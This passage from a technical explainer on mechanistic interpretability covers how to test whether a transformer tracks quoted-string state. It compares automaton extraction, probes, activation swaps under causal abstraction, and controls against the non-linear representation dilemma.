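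This last finding doesn't prove that the boards' states are missing from the model. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk taxi model had similar activations for intersections with the same legal turns, but they could still use the activations to tell the intersections apart. The inductive bias probe retrains the model, so it also measures what the model learns easily, which may differ from what the model tracks in normal use.

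Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on the orbits of planets. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it to predict gravitational forces, and its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to how the model received the positions. Each coordinate was encoded as one of 7,000 tokens, whose learned vectors only roughly preserved which positions were close together. With continuous coordinates and some noise in the training inputs, a transformer learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When Liu and colleagues also limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces. The original result came from one training setup, so it is weak evidence about what transformers in general can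 learn.

### Using the extracted automaton as a hypothesis

The methods can support each other. Extraction produces a list of states and transitions, and an intervention can test whether the model's activations follow it. Causal abstraction is the theory behind this test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a system to carry out an algorithm.

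Let L be the network and H the extracted machine. A map τ translates the network's activations into the machine's states, and a map ω translates each intervention i on the network into an intervention on the machine. The machine is an abstraction of the network if, for every such intervention,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where Run gives the values that result from running the system. In other words, changing the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the machine.

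Researchers usually make these changes by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another, as in activation patching. For example, they might copy the activations that supposedly hold the state from a run on `y = "cd` into a run on `x = 'ab`. This changes the machine's state from "inside single quotes" to "inside double quotes", so `"` should become more likely than `'` as the closing mark.

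The researcher then adds a single quote, which should now leave the string open. If the model treats the string as closed, the swap did not replace a running state. The researcher could then try a swap at the opening mark to test whether the model looks back at that mark instead.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the machine's. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two systems can agree under corresponding interventions without revealing where the network represents each variable, so a high score may still leave the location unclear. To locate the variables, the researcher has to assign each one its own part of the network.

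Individual neurons rarely correspond to a single variable, so the researcher usually rotates the activation space first. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation for which swapping a few of the new coordinates has the predicted effect. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that received two pairs of objects and answered yes if the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. Researchers could not align groups of its neurons with the expected algorithm, but after a rotation they could align the new coordinates with it.

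### Can any algorithm fit any model?

A good match between a model's states and an automaton's is weaker evidence when the researcher has more freedom in choosing how to pair them. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised an early version of this problem. If we may pair a physical system's states with an automaton's however we like, almost any object seems to implement almost any automaton. David Chalmers replied that the state must be divided into parts, and that the causal relations between those parts must also match.

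*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that causal conditions alone don't solve the problem for neural networks. If the map can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The most important is that different inputs always produce different activations. The activations then identify the whole input, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variables itself. For the quotation task, the map could recover the text, find the open string and compute the state, even if the network never represented that state separately.

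Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that researchers can learn such maps. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised Pythia models, which could not do the task.

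One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas a flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. But a linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so even a linear map may do part of the computation itself. Sutter and colleagues also say they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. Some small recurrent networks store sequences in a non-linear form, which a linear map would miss.

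Testing the map on kinds of input it wasn't trained on also helps. The flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. In their response, Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm the theorem allows, but their central argument is that a good explanation should predict behaviour on new inputs. For quotation marks, a researcher could train the map on short assignments and test it on file paths, dictionary keys and strings that contain apostrophes.

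The most direct way to address the problem is to run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the model. If it works as well there, a match on the trained model is no evidence that training produced the state, so a match is trustworthy only if it clearly beats this control. A further check is to test the map on a deliberately wrong machine, such as one in which either mark closes any string. If the map fits that machine equally well, the method cannot tell the two machines apart.

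### A combined procedure

No single method settles every version of the claim. For quoted strings, a researcher could combine the methods as follows.

1. Choose the texts, the input symbols and the rule for reading the model's answer. Include comments, apostrophes and earlier finished strings.
2. Extract a machine with L* and measure its fidelity on new texts, including longer ones. Check each difference from the correct machine by hand.
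3. Sample pairs of texts that the machine puts in the same state or in different states, and compare the continuations that the model allows.
4. Train probes for the machine's states at several layers and positions. Repeat this with a control task and an untrained model.
5. Write down what a running state and a lookup would each predict for the planned interventions.
6. Learn a linear map from activations to the machine's states. Swap activations between texts and check the next several outputs, using kinds of text that played no part in learning the map.
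7. Repeat the swaps on an untrained model and with a wrong machine.
8. Remove the directions found in step 6, or block attention to the opening mark, and compare the damage with that from random changes of the same size.

If the model passes steps 2 and 3 but fails step 6, the machine may still summarise the model's behaviour well, but the researcher should look for a different mechanism. If the model fails step 3 but the swaps work on short texts, it may represent the state at first and stop tracking it correctly later, like the taxi model.

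The table shows what each method can establish about quoted strings when the result is positive and the controls succeed.

| Method | Access needed | How predictions depend on the state | Where activations contain it | Whether the model uses it there | Whether the model carries it forward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extraction with L* | Outputs | Yes, for similar texts | No | No | No |
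| Compression and distinction tests | Token probabilities | Yes, for the sampled pairs | No | No | No |
| Inductive bias probe | Further training | Only on newly learned tasks | No | No | No |
| Probe with control tasks | Activations | No | Yes | No | No |
| Removal test | Ability to change activations | No | Only with a probe | Yes, if random removal does less harm | No |
| Circuit analysis | Ability to change activations and attention | Only for the chosen prompts | Yes | Yes, for the chosen prompts | Only if it tests later positions |
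| Extracted machine with activation swaps | Outputs and ability to change activations | Yes, for similar texts | Yes, with a restricted map | Yes | Yes, if later outputs also follow the machine |
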